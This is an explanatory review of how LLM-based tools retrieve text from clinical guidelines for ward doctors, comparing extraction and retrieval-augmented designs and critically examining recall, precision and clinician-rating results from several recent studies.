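# Clinician review of LLM tools that retrieve clinical guidelines: recall, precision and reliance

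## What does a guideline retrieval tool do, and what do recall and precision measure?

A guideline retrieval tool is software that takes a clinical question and returns text, or an answer based on text, from a set of clinical guidelines. Guidelines are consensus documents on how to assess and treat a condition and when to call for specialist help. In the UK, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes national guidelines, and hospitals write local ones that add details a national document cannot contain, such as the first-choice antibiotic for the bacteria in the area or the phone number of the intensive care team. Recent tools use a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to find the right passage. Some of their designers would rather show too much than leave something out, and count on the clinician to pick out the part that applies to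 the patient.

A typical user is a ward doctor who needs one fact. For example, the doctor has decided to give glyceryl trinitrate (GTN) through a drip to a patient with dangerously high blood pressure, and needs the starting rate, which is in the hospital's guideline on severe hypertension. To look it up by hand, the doctor first needs a free computer. Several of the medical students and new doctors in *The role of the smartphone* (2018), a UK interview study, liked a guideline app partly because it spared them from having to find one. The doctor must then find the guideline on the hospital intranet. *Comparison of a Novel Machine Learning–Based Clinical Query Platform* (Ejaz, Tsui and colleagues, 2025) reports a focus group with 14 clinicians at a hospital in North Wales, who commented on how difficult it was to find the right locally authorised document. Finally, the doctor has to find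 the rate within the document. An emergency clinician in *How Clinicians Decide* (2023) complained of having to "scroll quite a lot to get to the bit you actually want".

A doctor who has spent months in the same post may know exactly where to find a guideline. But new doctors move between hospitals, and guidelines differ from one hospital to the next, so they have to relearn this with each move. Doctors who cannot find the local guideline turn to the open web, where the clinicians in Ejaz and colleagues' focus group worried about misinformation.

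### From PDF to answer

Hospitals often keep their guidelines as PDF files, so the first step is to turn them into text that a program can search. In *Clean & Clear*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2025) describe a chatbot for University College London Hospital (UCLH). They ran character-recognition software over the PDFs, corrected its errors by hand, and put the section name in front of every line. The section name matters because the tool later retrieves lines individually, and a starting rate is useless or even harmful without the name of the drug.

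Longer documents need to be split into passages, or "chunks". In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) split 300 NICE guidelines, averaging 9,611 words each, into 10,195 chunks. They split each guideline at its main headings, divided any piece longer than 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens with their neighbours. If a dose lands in one chunk and the exception for kidney disease in the next, the tool may return the first without the second. Lewis and colleagues let the parts of a divided piece overlap by 50 tokens, which keeps a sentence at the border whole but is too short to include an exception half a page away.

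Later steps cannot recover anything lost in the conversion, and flowcharts and tables are the obvious worry. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write out each figure and table as plain text. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group behind the UCLH chatbot, used only guidelines in text form and listed the absence of tables and flowcharts as a limitation.

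Next the tool chooses a guideline. In both papers by Ive's group, the model receives the question with a list of topics and replies with one of them. In SafeLLM it must pick the closest topic even when none fits, so a doctor may get text on a related subject if the hospital has no guideline on the right one. Ive and colleagues argue that a question from the ward usually concerns a single diagnosis, and that the guideline for an acute problem normally has a section on special groups, such as patients with chronic kidney disease. That seems reasonable for the GTN question, but less so for a patient with two acute problems at once. If the model picks the wrong guideline, the tool misses every relevant line, however well the rest of the software works.

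Other designs skip this choice. Lewis and colleagues search all the chunks at once, score each by shared keywords (using a method called BM25) and by similarity of meaning (using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text), and pass the ten best to the model. Zhang and colleagues give a model a summary of about 250 characters for every section and have it pick the sections worth reading.

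In line selection, the program numbers every line of the chosen guideline, and the model outputs only the numbers of the lines relevant to the question. How many it picks depends a good deal on the instruction. For the UCLH chatbot, Ive and colleagues asked for the minimum relevant lines. SafeLLM prints a prompt that calls for the maximum number of relevant lines and instructs the model to include a line when unsure, though the paper's main text describes the goal as a minimal set. Changing one sentence in this way can make a tool include too many lines instead of omitting relevant ones.

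### Extraction and retrieval-augmented generation

Once the model has picked its line numbers, ordinary code looks up those lines and prints them, so the model can't change the wording. This is a form of extraction, which means showing guideline text word for word. Ive and colleagues also tested asking the model to copy the relevant sentences, but then the model produces the words itself, and only the instruction stops it from changing them.

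In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software first finds passages, and then a model writes an answer from them. Lewis and colleagues instruct their model to use only the passages supplied, and to reply that it found no relevant NICE guidelines if the passages do not help. The doctor with the GTN question would get a sentence or two of prose instead of a block of guideline text.

A tool that prints stored lines cannot invent a dose, but it also cannot combine a dose from one section with a warning from another into a single instruction, or work out which branch of a conditional rule fits this patient. A RAG tool can do both, and its answers can be short, but the model may drop a step, add something the guideline does not contain, or change wording that mattered.

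A tool can quote a guideline word for word and still choose the wrong passage. One sample prompt in *Clean & Clear* asks how to define a hypertensive emergency and supplies five lines, numbered from 0. Line 0 holds the definition, but the sample answer is "1", the line that defines hypertensive urgency, a different condition without organ damage. This is probably a slip in the write-up, since Ive and colleagues paraphrased their examples for publication. But a tool that made the same choice on a ward would show an accurate quotation that answers a different question.

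Some tools fall in between. Zhang and colleagues have the model write its answer in prose and attach to each claim a short quotation and the name of the section it comes from. Code then checks that the quotation appears in that section, allowing for some differences in capitals, punctuation and ellipses. Because the code only compares strings, it can confirm that the words are in the guideline but not that they support the claim.

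The designs also differ in how much filtering they leave to the doctor. Filtering here means separating the text that applies to the patient from the text that does not. A RAG model does much of it before the doctor sees anything, and the doctor cannot easily tell what it discarded. An extraction tool with a prompt that errs towards including text leaves most of it to the doctor.

### Recall, precision and F1

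Two kinds of error follow from this. Relevant guideline text that the tool fails to show is an omission. Text that it shows and the question did not need is surplus text, which may be entirely correct in itself. Recall falls with omissions, and precision falls with surplus text:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant text shown}}{\text{all relevant text in the guidelines}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant text shown}}{\text{all text shown}}$$

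Some authors use "precision" more broadly. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) count invented claims as precision errors in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, which is about tools that search patient records. By their definition, low precision in a tool that writes prose can mean that the answer is false, whereas in a tool that prints stored lines it means only that the doctor has more irrelevant text to read past.

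F1 combines the two measures into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. It stays close to the lower of the two values, so a tool can have a high F1 only if both are high.

The guidelines behind the UCLH chatbot average 47 lines and 950 words. Suppose one guideline has exactly 47 lines, 4 of which are relevant to the doctor's question. Three possible outputs would score as follows on recall and precision.

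| Output | Lines shown | Relevant lines shown | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole guideline | 47 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| A generous selection | 10 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| A tight selection | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The first row describes a program that prints the entire document, which requires no AI. It has perfect recall for every question the document can answer, but the doctor still has to search the whole text. A recall of 1.00 therefore proves little unless we also know how much text the tool returned. The row also gives a baseline for precision. Lines drawn at random from this guideline would be relevant 4 times in 47 on average, so a tool with a precision near 0.09 is choosing no better than chance, whatever its recall. The baseline depends on the question. If 20 of the 47 lines were relevant, printing everything would give a precision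 of 0.43.

Accuracy, the share of lines that the tool correctly sorts into relevant and irrelevant, has the opposite problem. The Stanford NLP Group's textbook on information retrieval points out that when nearly everything in a collection is irrelevant, a system can score well on accuracy by returning nothing. Here, a tool that returned nothing would classify 43 of the 47 lines correctly, an accuracy of 91 percent.

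The other two rows show a problem with F1, which ranks the tight selection well above the generous one even though the tight selection leaves out a quarter of what the doctor needed. If the missing line is a contraindication, few doctors would agree with that ranking. Some weighted versions of the score favour recall, but the weight has to be quite heavy before the order changes. When recall counts as twice as important as precision, the tight selection still scores slightly higher, at 0.79 to 0.77. When it counts as three times as important, the generous selection scores higher, at 0.87 to 0.77. The formula doesn't determine the right weight, so choosing it requires a judgement about harm.

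Many tools rank text by how well it matches the question, and then someone must choose where to cut the list. The Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* gives the usual solution, which is to compute both measures on the top k results:

$$\text{recall at } k = \frac{\text{relevant results in the top } k}{\text{all relevant results}} \qquad \text{precision at } k = \frac{\text{relevant results in the top } k}{k}$$

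Suppose a tool ranks the 47 lines and the 4 relevant ones come 1st, 2nd, 5th and 12th. The top 5 results have a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.60. To include the last relevant line, the tool must show 12 lines, which lowers precision to 0.33. Showing more lines never lowers recall but usually lowers precision.

Papers do not all define recall at k the same way. Lewis and colleagues wrote each test question from one chunk and count only that chunk as correct. Their Recall@10 is the share of questions with that chunk in the first ten results. This matches the formula above when each question has only one relevant chunk. If the full answer is spread over four chunks, the tool can find the designated one, miss the other three, and still be counted as successful.

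### What counts as a hit

The worked example counted lines, but counting other units gives different scores for the same output. If the 4 relevant lines are long and hold 120 of the guideline's 950 words, printing the whole guideline has a precision of 0.13 by words and 0.09 by lines.

In SafeLLM, Ive and colleagues compare the output with a reference answer by individual words, and also by clinical terms such as drugs and symptoms, which a separate program extracts. Both methods give credit for partial matches. If the tool misses the line with the GTN starting rate but prints another line that mentions GTN, the term "GTN" counts as found, although the doctor still doesn't have the rate. A term recall of 0.90 may therefore be a much weaker result than showing 90 percent of the relevant lines. The paper also reports ROUGE-L, which gives less credit for scattered matches because it rewards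 words that appear in the same order as in the reference.

Scoring by larger units, such as documents or sections, can understate how much useful information a tool finds. Roberts and colleagues distinguish recall by document from recall by fact, and consider recall by fact more medically informative. If two documents contain the same dose, a tool that finds only one of them misses half the documents but none of the facts. Zhang and colleagues score retrieval by section and count only the section from which they generated the question as correct. They acknowledge that an equally good passage elsewhere in the guidelines scores as a miss. Their measure therefore understates how often the tool finds usable text.

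SafeLLM has three sets of questions and made the reference answers differently for each, so scores from the three sets are not on a common scale, even for the same tool. For the UCLH guidelines, clinicians picked out the relevant lines, so a perfect match is possible. For a set of cancer guidelines from Somerset, clinicians wrote answers in their own words, so a tool that prints the guideline verbatim loses marks whenever the wording differs, for example when the clinician wrote "stop" and the guideline has "discontinue". For the NICE guidelines, a language model generated each question from a paragraph, and experts reviewed the results.

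Even clinicians who pick lines from the same page can disagree about which ones are relevant. The UCLH text on GTN, as Ive and colleagues paraphrase it, notes that the drug loses its effect over time and that doctors should avoid using it for more than 24 hours. A clinician writing the reference answer to a question about dose could reasonably include that note or leave it out. If they leave it out, a tool that shows it loses precision, and if they include it, a tool that omits it loses recall.

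Most of these test questions also have an answer in the guidelines, which makes the tools look better. Zhang and colleagues built their questions from the guidelines and describe the setup as relatively favourable. When the guidelines contain nothing relevant, recall is undefined because its formula divides by zero, and everything the tool shows is irrelevant.

### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

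Recall and precision describe the results a tool shows the doctor, but they don't measure what the doctor does with them. Discussions of that use repeatedly include two terms from the study of people and automated systems.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a doctor to act on wrong advice, such as a dose taken from a retrieved line about a different drug. It can also lead a doctor to miss something the tool left out, such as a contraindication, because the answer looks complete and the doctor never opens the guideline. The worry is older than LLMs. In the interview study *'It makes life so much easier'* (2021), a trainee doctor complained of colleagues who "just do what MicroGuide advises" without considering the patient. MicroGuide is a phone app that shows hospital antibiotic guidelines.

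Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A doctor who accepts everything or rejects everything fails at this, though rejecting everything is harder to notice because it only wastes time and leaves a good tool unused. When a tool extracts lines from a guideline, the doctor has to judge whether each line is right for this patient, and should ignore one that isn't, even if it reproduces the guideline exactly.

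## What did the tests of recall-first extraction find?

Ive's group ran the two most direct tests of extraction that favours recall. In *Clean & Clear*, seven doctors tried the UCLH chatbot, which uses a small model. A year later, *SafeLLM* compared four ways of extracting text, using larger models and 646 questions. In both studies, the tools found most of the relevant text but also printed a lot of surplus text. Neither study tested whether a doctor who doesn't yet know the answer can find it among the surplus.

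### A small model and six guidelines

The chatbot uses Llama-3.1-8B, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card in the hospital. Ive and colleagues tested it on six UCLH guidelines. Two of the authors wrote three questions for each guideline and worked out the correct answers.

| Guideline | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
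| Pancreatitis | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA) | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Hypokalaemia (low potassium) | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Severe hypertension | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Hot swollen joint | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The tool found every line it was supposed to find, but on average more than half of its output was surplus. Ive and colleagues consider precision less critical here because "clinical experts can further filter and refine the retrieved information". The argument that the tool is safe depends on clinicians being able to do this.

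The paper includes the chatbot's answer to the question about the intravenous dose of GTN. The answer starts with blood pressure targets for the first hour, hours two to six and the following day or two, along with advice on adding a second drug and introducing tablets. It then gives the infusion instructions, with a starting rate of 1 to 3 mg an hour. All of this comes from the guideline, and much of it will matter for the same patient later in the day, but a doctor setting the pump has to read past the targets to find the rate.

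The result for the hot swollen joint is much worse. When recall is 1.00, the number of lines shown equals the number of relevant lines divided by precision. At a precision of 0.10, the tool would therefore show 40 lines for a question with 4 relevant lines, and the guidelines in this study average only 47 lines. The tool may have shown nearly the whole guideline on this topic, but it's hard to be sure because Ive and colleagues don't give the length of each guideline.

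Some of the surplus reflects how strictly the authors wrote the correct answers. For example, when asked whether a patient with new pericarditis needs admission, the chatbot printed a few phrases that the correct answer lacked. The clinicians who had written that answer agreed that the phrases were supportive but not essential.

### Five runs pooled into one answer

The perfect recall comes from pooled answers. At default settings a model can choose different lines each time it receives the same question. For the scores in the table, Ive and colleagues ran each question five times and combined the results. They don't spell out the rule for combining them. If a line had to appear in only one of the five runs, pooling would raise recall considerably by itself. Suppose each run has an independent 80 percent chance of picking a certain relevant line. The chance that at least one of the five picks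 it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.8)^5 \approx 0.9997$$

Surplus lines accumulate in the same way. If each of five runs wrongly picks a line 10 percent of the time, that line would appear in about 41 percent of pooled answers (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). Real runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller in practice.

A stricter rule would keep a line only if the number of runs that select it meets a threshold. *UTSA-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) describes a system that selects sentences from patient records this way. With the invented numbers above, requiring three runs out of five would keep the relevant line 94 percent of the time and the surplus line about 1 percent. Raising the threshold reduces surplus text but increases omissions.

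Ive and colleagues ran each of the seven doctors' questions only once because of the quality of the hospital's connection, so the doctors never saw pooled answers. The doctors rated 32 of the 39 answers to the fixed questions satisfactory and found minor additions in five, a major addition in one and a major omission in one. They also read short patient scenarios and asked their own questions, which produced another 16 answers. They rated 11 of these satisfactory and found minor additions in three, a minor omission in one and a major omission in one.

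That makes two major omissions in 55 answers, or about 4 percent. With so few answers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 12.5 percent. The paper's abstract gives the 100 percent recall but not the omissions. Ive and colleagues expect pooling several responses to reduce major errors once the tool is in use. They may well be right about omissions, but pooling would probably make the answers longer.

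The doctors' own questions also got less relevant answers. They rated 44 percent of these answers as very relevant, compared with 85 percent of the answers to fixed questions. Ive and colleagues attribute this mainly to phrasing by doctors who weren't used to LLM tools, and suggest teaching them to ask questions that match the guidelines more closely. They note that the chatbot may print a larger part of the guideline when a question is vague. Another likely reason is that the researchers wrote the fixed questions with the guidelines in front of them, which a doctor on a ward doesn't have. The answers to the doctors' own questions are therefore probably the better guide to real use, although there were only 16 of them.

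### The doctors already had the answer

In both tasks, the doctors searched the PDF by hand before typing the question into the chatbot, then compared its output with what they had found. This is a sensible way to catch omissions, because it's hard to notice that a line is missing if you don't know it exists.

It is very limited evidence about filtering, though. A doctor who has just read that the infusion starts at 1 to 3 mg an hour will spot that line on a crowded screen almost at once, but one who hasn't read it must work out which of several numbers is the starting rate and whether anything else on the screen changes it for this patient. Ive and colleagues also asked for ratings of the text rather than a treatment decision, so no doctor in the study could have acted on the wrong line.

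The participants had one to four years of experience after graduating, which makes them plausible users. Six of the seven worked in the same neurosurgery department, and all six said they needed the UCLH guidelines more than once a week or daily. They may have been more familiar with these documents than a doctor in the first week of a new post.

The reported times are also inconsistent. Finding the answers by hand, including searching the intranet, took 90 seconds on average, and using the chatbot took 34. The text gives these as times for three questions together, but the column headings in the results table label them "per question". The abstract gives 30 and 10 seconds, roughly a third of each figure, so the longer times probably do cover all three questions.

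As Ive and colleagues describe it, the chatbot's 34 seconds include the doctor's typing and the model's response but not the reading, which takes longer the more surplus text there is. The manual time runs until the doctor has identified the answer. So the threefold speed-up compares the time to find an answer with the time to produce a text that contains it. In another respect, the comparison may be unfair to the chatbot, because a doctor who looks up three facts in one guideline needs to find the document only once, while a doctor with a single question would have to make the same search for one fact.

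The doctors also wanted to know why the model had chosen its lines, so Ive and colleagues used a version of Llama trained to write out its reasoning. For a question about diagnosing DKA, the model went through the guideline in order, explained that most lines concerned treatment or monitoring, and kept only 2 of 31. Two doctors rated 18 of the model's explanations and found the reasoning very good in 13, slightly flawed in 4 and seriously flawed in 1.

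### Four strategies and their prompts

For *SafeLLM*, Ive and colleagues set the models' temperature to 0, which makes the output nearly the same each time, and they don't describe any pooling. They used 96 questions on UCLH guidelines, 50 on cancer guidelines from Somerset and 500 on NICE guidelines. After choosing a guideline, the model followed one of four strategies:

- In line selection, the prompt tells the model to select the maximum number of relevant lines and, when unsure, to include a line.
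- In copying, the model reproduces the text itself. The prompt tells it to prefer the minimum set of lines that fully answers the question.
- In the draft-first strategy, which the paper calls JuniorDoc, one model answers from memory as a junior doctor might. A second model receives that draft and the guideline, and copies the maximum number of sentences that support, correct or add to the draft.
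- In the minimal-safety strategy, the model copies the smallest set of sentences that answers the question. It labels each sentence as an answer, a required detail or safety-critical.

The table gives word-level scores for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the two sets of hospital guidelines, and for DeepSeek-V3 on NICE. The reference answers average 39 words for UCLH, 37 for Somerset and 28 for NICE.

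| Guidelines | Strategy | Recall | Precision | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLH | Line selection | 0.94 | 0.54 | 109 |
| UCLH | Draft-first | 0.87 | 0.42 | 118 |
| UCLH | Copying | 0.83 | 0.79 | 45 |
| UCLH | Minimal safety | 0.80 | 0.74 | 45 |
| Somerset | Line selection | 0.57 | 0.23 | 147 |
| Somerset | Draft-first | 0.64 | 0.12 | 223 |
| Somerset | Copying | 0.53 | 0.42 | 41 |
| Somerset | Minimal safety | 0.49 | 0.41 | 35 |
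| NICE | Line selection | 0.89 | 0.28 | 223 |
| NICE | Draft-first | 0.90 | 0.25 | 147 |
| NICE | Copying | 0.86 | 0.64 | 66 |
| NICE | Minimal safety | 0.86 | 0.42 | 78 |

The Somerset scores are low for every strategy because clinicians wrote those reference answers in their own words.

On the UCLH guidelines, line selection has the best recall and copying has the best precision. The abstract of *SafeLLM* describes line selection as outperforming copying, which is true of recall, but copying has the higher F1 (0.77 against 0.63). By a rough calculation, line selection prints about 64 more words per answer than copying, and its 11-point gain in recall amounts to four or five more words of a typical reference answer. The extra length could easily be worthwhile if those four or five words are a dose or a contraindication, but the averages don't show how often they are.

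The prompts differ in how much text the model should choose, as well as in their use of line numbers. For line selection and draft-first, the model had instructions to choose as much relevant text as possible, while for copying and minimal safety it had instructions to choose as little as would do. Ive and colleagues report results for six combinations of guidelines and model on full guidelines. In all six, both "maximum" strategies have higher recall, lower precision and longer answers than both "minimum" strategies. The paper contains no test of line selection with a minimal prompt, or of copying with a generous one, so the instruction about quantity, rather than the line numbers, may explain much of the difference.

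The methods section describes line selection as finding a minimal set, but the answers were nearly three times as long as the references, which fits the printed prompt much better than that description.

Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, come closer to isolating the effect of the prompt. They had models extract passages from computational linguistics papers, once with a default prompt and once with a prompt that encouraged broader selection. With Mistral Small, the broader prompt raised word recall from 56 to 73 percent and lowered precision from 40 to 34 percent. With two other models, recall rose by 12 and 16 points, and precision again fell.

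None of the systems in that test had a recall above 73 percent. The test was small, with 20 queries and 100 passages, and the authors judged relevance themselves. Deciding which part of a research paper answers a vague query is also harder than finding a dose in a protocol. Still, the result suggests that recall on UCLH guidelines was near-perfect partly because the documents were short and the questions focused, and we shouldn't expect such high recall everywhere.

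### What the clinicians thought of the answers

Three clinicians who co-wrote *SafeLLM* rated the answers to the 96 UCLH questions under line selection and under minimal safety. They could see the guidelines but not the reference answers.

| Completeness | Line selection | Minimal safety |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
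| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

Sixteen of the minimal-safety answers had a major omission, and none of the line-selection answers did. This is the strongest result in either paper in favour of printing more text. The minimal-safety prompt has a label for safety-critical sentences, but its instruction to be brief seems to have outweighed its instruction to be safe. For example, when asked about treatment for pericarditis, the model left out the drug that protects the stomach, the advice on gastrointestinal side effects and the cardiology follow-up.

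The additions under line selection look mild by comparison. In one that the raters called minor, the question was whom to contact about a patient with pancreatitis. The answer gave the contacts and the criteria for calling intensive care, but also included sections on imaging and ongoing management.

The figure of zero may understate major omissions, however. The raters also judged four of the 96 line-selection answers irrelevant. An irrelevant answer presumably lacks what the doctor needed, which seems like a major omission. But each answer could receive only one label for completeness, so an answer that printed the wrong text and missed the right text may have been counted as an addition. If all four are counted as major omissions, the rate is 4.2 percent, close to the rate in the doctors' single runs of the earlier chatbot. Even a true zero out of 96 would be compatible with an underlying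 rate of about 3 percent.

The raters were also judging their own group's system, and one of them had helped to create the UCLH questions. Only 12 questions were rated by all three. They all agreed on relevance for three of these and on completeness for six, though most disagreements were between neighbouring categories such as "just right" and "minor addition". Disagreements of that kind can't explain a gap as large as 16 to zero, but the difference between minor and major additions is less certain.

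The clinicians didn't rate copying, even though it had the best F1 and answers as short as those of minimal safety. Its recall on the UCLH guidelines was only slightly higher than that of minimal safety, so its answers might well have had major omissions too.

### What line selection guarantees

One advantage of line selection is that the model can't change the wording, whatever the prompt. Ive and colleagues found no content from outside the guideline in any of their tests of the chatbot. This was predictable from the design, provided that the conversion from PDF had introduced no errors.

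Models asked to copy a passage do not always copy it exactly. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on copying passages from contracts, scientific articles and code, and counted only exact matches as correct. Three small open models averaged 62 percent on scientific articles and 14 percent on contracts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of three better-known models in the same test, scored 56 percent on contracts. The models typically wrote a plausible but wrong word in the middle of a passage or continued past its end. The contract task was unusually strict about format, and many such errors would be harmless in a guideline. But a copying error could also change a digit in a dose, and nothing in the copying strategy would prevent that.

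A model can also copy every sentence correctly and still misrepresent the source. *TimeStampEval* (2025) describes how GPT-5 was supposed to return a speaker's last three sentences but returned passages that weren't next to each other. Line selection does not prevent this. If the model picks lines 12 and 40, the code prints them one below the other, and a reader may take the second as a continuation of the first. The UCLH chatbot keeps section names with its lines, which helps reduce this risk.

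The guarantee applies to lines, and a line isn't always a complete statement. If a guideline breaks a sentence after "do not" and the model picks only the next line, the tool prints an exact quotation with the opposite meaning. Shorter lines make this more likely. Lines averaged 20 words in the chatbot study, but in the documents used in *SafeLLM* they average about 10 words for UCLH and 6 for NICE.

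### Longer guidelines

Line selection loses its lead on longer guidelines. UCLH guidelines in *SafeLLM* average 746 words, against 3,153 for Somerset and 5,224 for NICE. On Somerset, the draft-first strategy has the best recall. On NICE, it has the best word recall with two of the three models and the best recall of clinical terms with all three, at 95 to 97 percent. With GPT-5-mini, line selection still recovers the most words (0.94 against 0.92), but its answers average 441 words and its precision is 0.15. An instruction to include any line that might be relevant has a much larger effect when the model is given 881 lines instead of 73.

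Ive and colleagues suggest that the draft helps the model find evidence in a long text. A question about a breathless patient may not mention a particular drug, but a draft answer probably will, and the second model can then look for sentences about that drug. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (2025) gives this some independent support. It covers patients' questions about their hospital notes, and "answer first" prompting did better on them than the alternatives, although the best overall score was only 42 percent.

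Line length may also be part of the explanation. A NICE reference statement averages 28 words, so it would span four or five of the six-word lines, and under line selection the model has to pick all of them to recover the whole statement. The draft-first strategy avoids this problem because it works with full sentences. Ive and colleagues don't test either explanation, but joining broken lines into sentences before numbering them would be an easy experiment.

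The low precision on NICE understates how much of the output applies to the patient. The questions follow the method in *Building a Silver-Standard Dataset from NICE Guidelines for Clinical LLMs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A model extracted ten statements from each guideline and wrote five patient scenarios for each statement, with that statement as the only correct answer. Anything else that applies to the patient counts as surplus.

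One of their scenarios describes an asthmatic patient on beta-blockers with a life-threatening reaction that persists despite adrenaline injections. The reference answer says how to mix an adrenaline infusion. GPT-5 extracted advice to get expert help, start an infusion and keep repeating the injections until it is running. It also included a line saying that adrenaline may work less well in patients on beta-blockers and that doctors should then consider glucagon. GPT-5's answer was one of its two worst by the automatic scores. Leaving out the mixing instructions was a real omission, but the line about glucagon, which lowered the precision score, was the only one specific to this patient's medication.

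### Text lost before the model picks lines

One way to deal with a long guideline is to cut it down before the model picks lines. Ive and colleagues tried this by keeping only the sections most similar to the question. On Somerset it helped, and the word recall of line selection rose from 0.57 to 0.65. On NICE it reduced the text from about 5,000 words to 835. Line selection then had the best term recall of the four strategies, and the authors count this in its favour. But that recall was only about 0.72, compared with 0.85 to 0.94 when the model saw the full guideline. The cut had apparently removed relevant text before the model could select it. (The word-level scores in that table are identical to those for the full guidelines, probably by mistake, so only the scores for clinical terms are usable.)

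Choosing the wrong guideline has the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose the tool picks the right guideline for a share *a* of questions and finds a share *r* of the relevant text within it. If the wrong guidelines contain nothing relevant, then

$$\text{overall recall} = a \times r$$

With *a* at 0.95, overall recall can't exceed 0.95, even if the choice of lines is perfect. Prompting the model to include lines when unsure can't raise this limit, because when the tool has the wrong document, it only prints more of it. Pooling several choices of lines doesn't help either if they all come from the same wrong guideline.

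Neither paper reports how often the model chose the right guideline. In the chatbot study the model had six to choose from, and nearly all the fixed questions named the condition. A hospital has many more guidelines, and some are easy to confuse. For example, the UCLH set in *SafeLLM* includes both DKA and the hyperosmolar hyperglycaemic state (HHS), two emergencies with high blood sugar that need different treatment. If a doctor asks about fluids for a drowsy patient with very high blood sugar and doesn't name the diagnosis, the tool could print the DKA instructions word for word when the patient has HHS. The chatbot's sample answers end with a line that names the guideline, so a doctor who reads to the end might notice the mistake.

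## Why does finding more relevant text bring in more surplus text?

In *SafeLLM*, line selection printed surplus text partly because the prompt told the model to include a line when unsure. Many other tools have no such instruction. They rank every passage by score and show those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off lets in more relevant text, but usually lets in surplus text much faster.

### Scores and cut-offs

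BM25, the keyword method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Lewis and colleagues, whose tool searches 300 NICE guidelines, give the score of a passage D for a question Q as

$$\text{score}(D,Q) = \sum_{q \in Q} \text{IDF}(q) \cdot \frac{f(q,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q,D) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here f(q, D) is the number of times the word q occurs in the passage, |D| is the passage's length, and avgdl is the average passage length. The constant k₁ limits how much repeating a word can add to the score, and b sets how much a long passage's score is reduced. IDF gives rarer words more weight. Among the 10,195 passages in this collection, a word that occurs in ten of them would weigh about ten times as much as a word that occurs in half of them, so "glyceryl" counts for far more than "dose".

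The other common score compares the embedding of the question with that of each passage. The software scales both lists of numbers to a length of 1, multiplies them position by position and adds up the results. A total near 1 means the texts are similar in meaning. Lewis and colleagues illustrate this with a question about a clot-dissolving treatment for someone who has had symptoms of deep vein thrombosis for a month. A passage on hormone replacement therapy scores 0.15. The NICE recommendation on the clot-dissolving treatment scores 0.95, even though it covers only symptoms that have lasted less than 14 days. A passage that recommended the treatment after a month would probably score about as high, because the score mostly reflects the topic.

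Neither score measures whether the doctor needs the passage. Suppose the ward doctor asks for the starting rate of GTN. Passages about GTN for chest pain or heart failure will rank well because they contain the drug's name. A warning against giving nitrates to someone who has just taken sildenafil may contain neither "GTN" nor "rate", so BM25 could give it a score of zero. A cut-off low enough to include the warning also lets in the passages on chest pain.

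Precision usually falls as the list gets longer, for a simple reason. Suppose h of the first k passages are relevant, and the next one has a probability p of being relevant. Adding it raises the expected precision only if

$$p > \frac{h}{k}$$

A decent ranking puts the passages most likely to be relevant first, so p falls further down the list. Once p is lower than the share of passages already shown that are relevant, each additional passage lowers precision on average.

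Relevant text is also very rare in a large collection. If one passage out of 10,195 answers the question, and the search lets through just one in every thousand irrelevant passages, the doctor gets about ten surplus passages along with the right one.

A designer can set the cut-off as a fixed number of passages or as a minimum score. With a fixed number, the tool shows surplus text even when the guidelines contain nothing on the question. A minimum score could produce an empty list in that case, but may not do so reliably. *GuidedRAG* (2026) tested 540 questions that its documents couldn't answer. At a minimum similarity of 0.83, which the paper calls a sensible balance of precision and recall, the search returned a quarter of the collection on average.

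### Ten passages for one answer

If a question has R relevant passages and the tool shows k passages, precision can't exceed R/k. If only one passage is relevant and the tool shows ten, precision is at most 10 percent, however good the search is.

The main retrieval test by Lewis and colleagues has this form, with 7,901 questions and one correct passage for each. Their best search put the correct passage first for 81 percent of the questions and among the first ten for 99.1 percent. They don't report precision for this test, but its average is recall divided by the number of passages shown. The last column compares each row with the one above and gives the number of extra passages the tool must show for each additional question for which it finds the correct passage.

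| Passages shown | Recall | Precision | Extra passages per additional hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.0% | – |
| 5 | 98.2% | 19.6% | 23 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 9.9% | about 560 |
| 15 | 99.5% | 6.6% | about 1,250 |

The first few additional relevant passages bring in little surplus text. After that, the number of surplus passages retrieved for each relevant one rises steeply, and a designer who wants the last half percent of relevant passages has to accept thousands of surplus ones.

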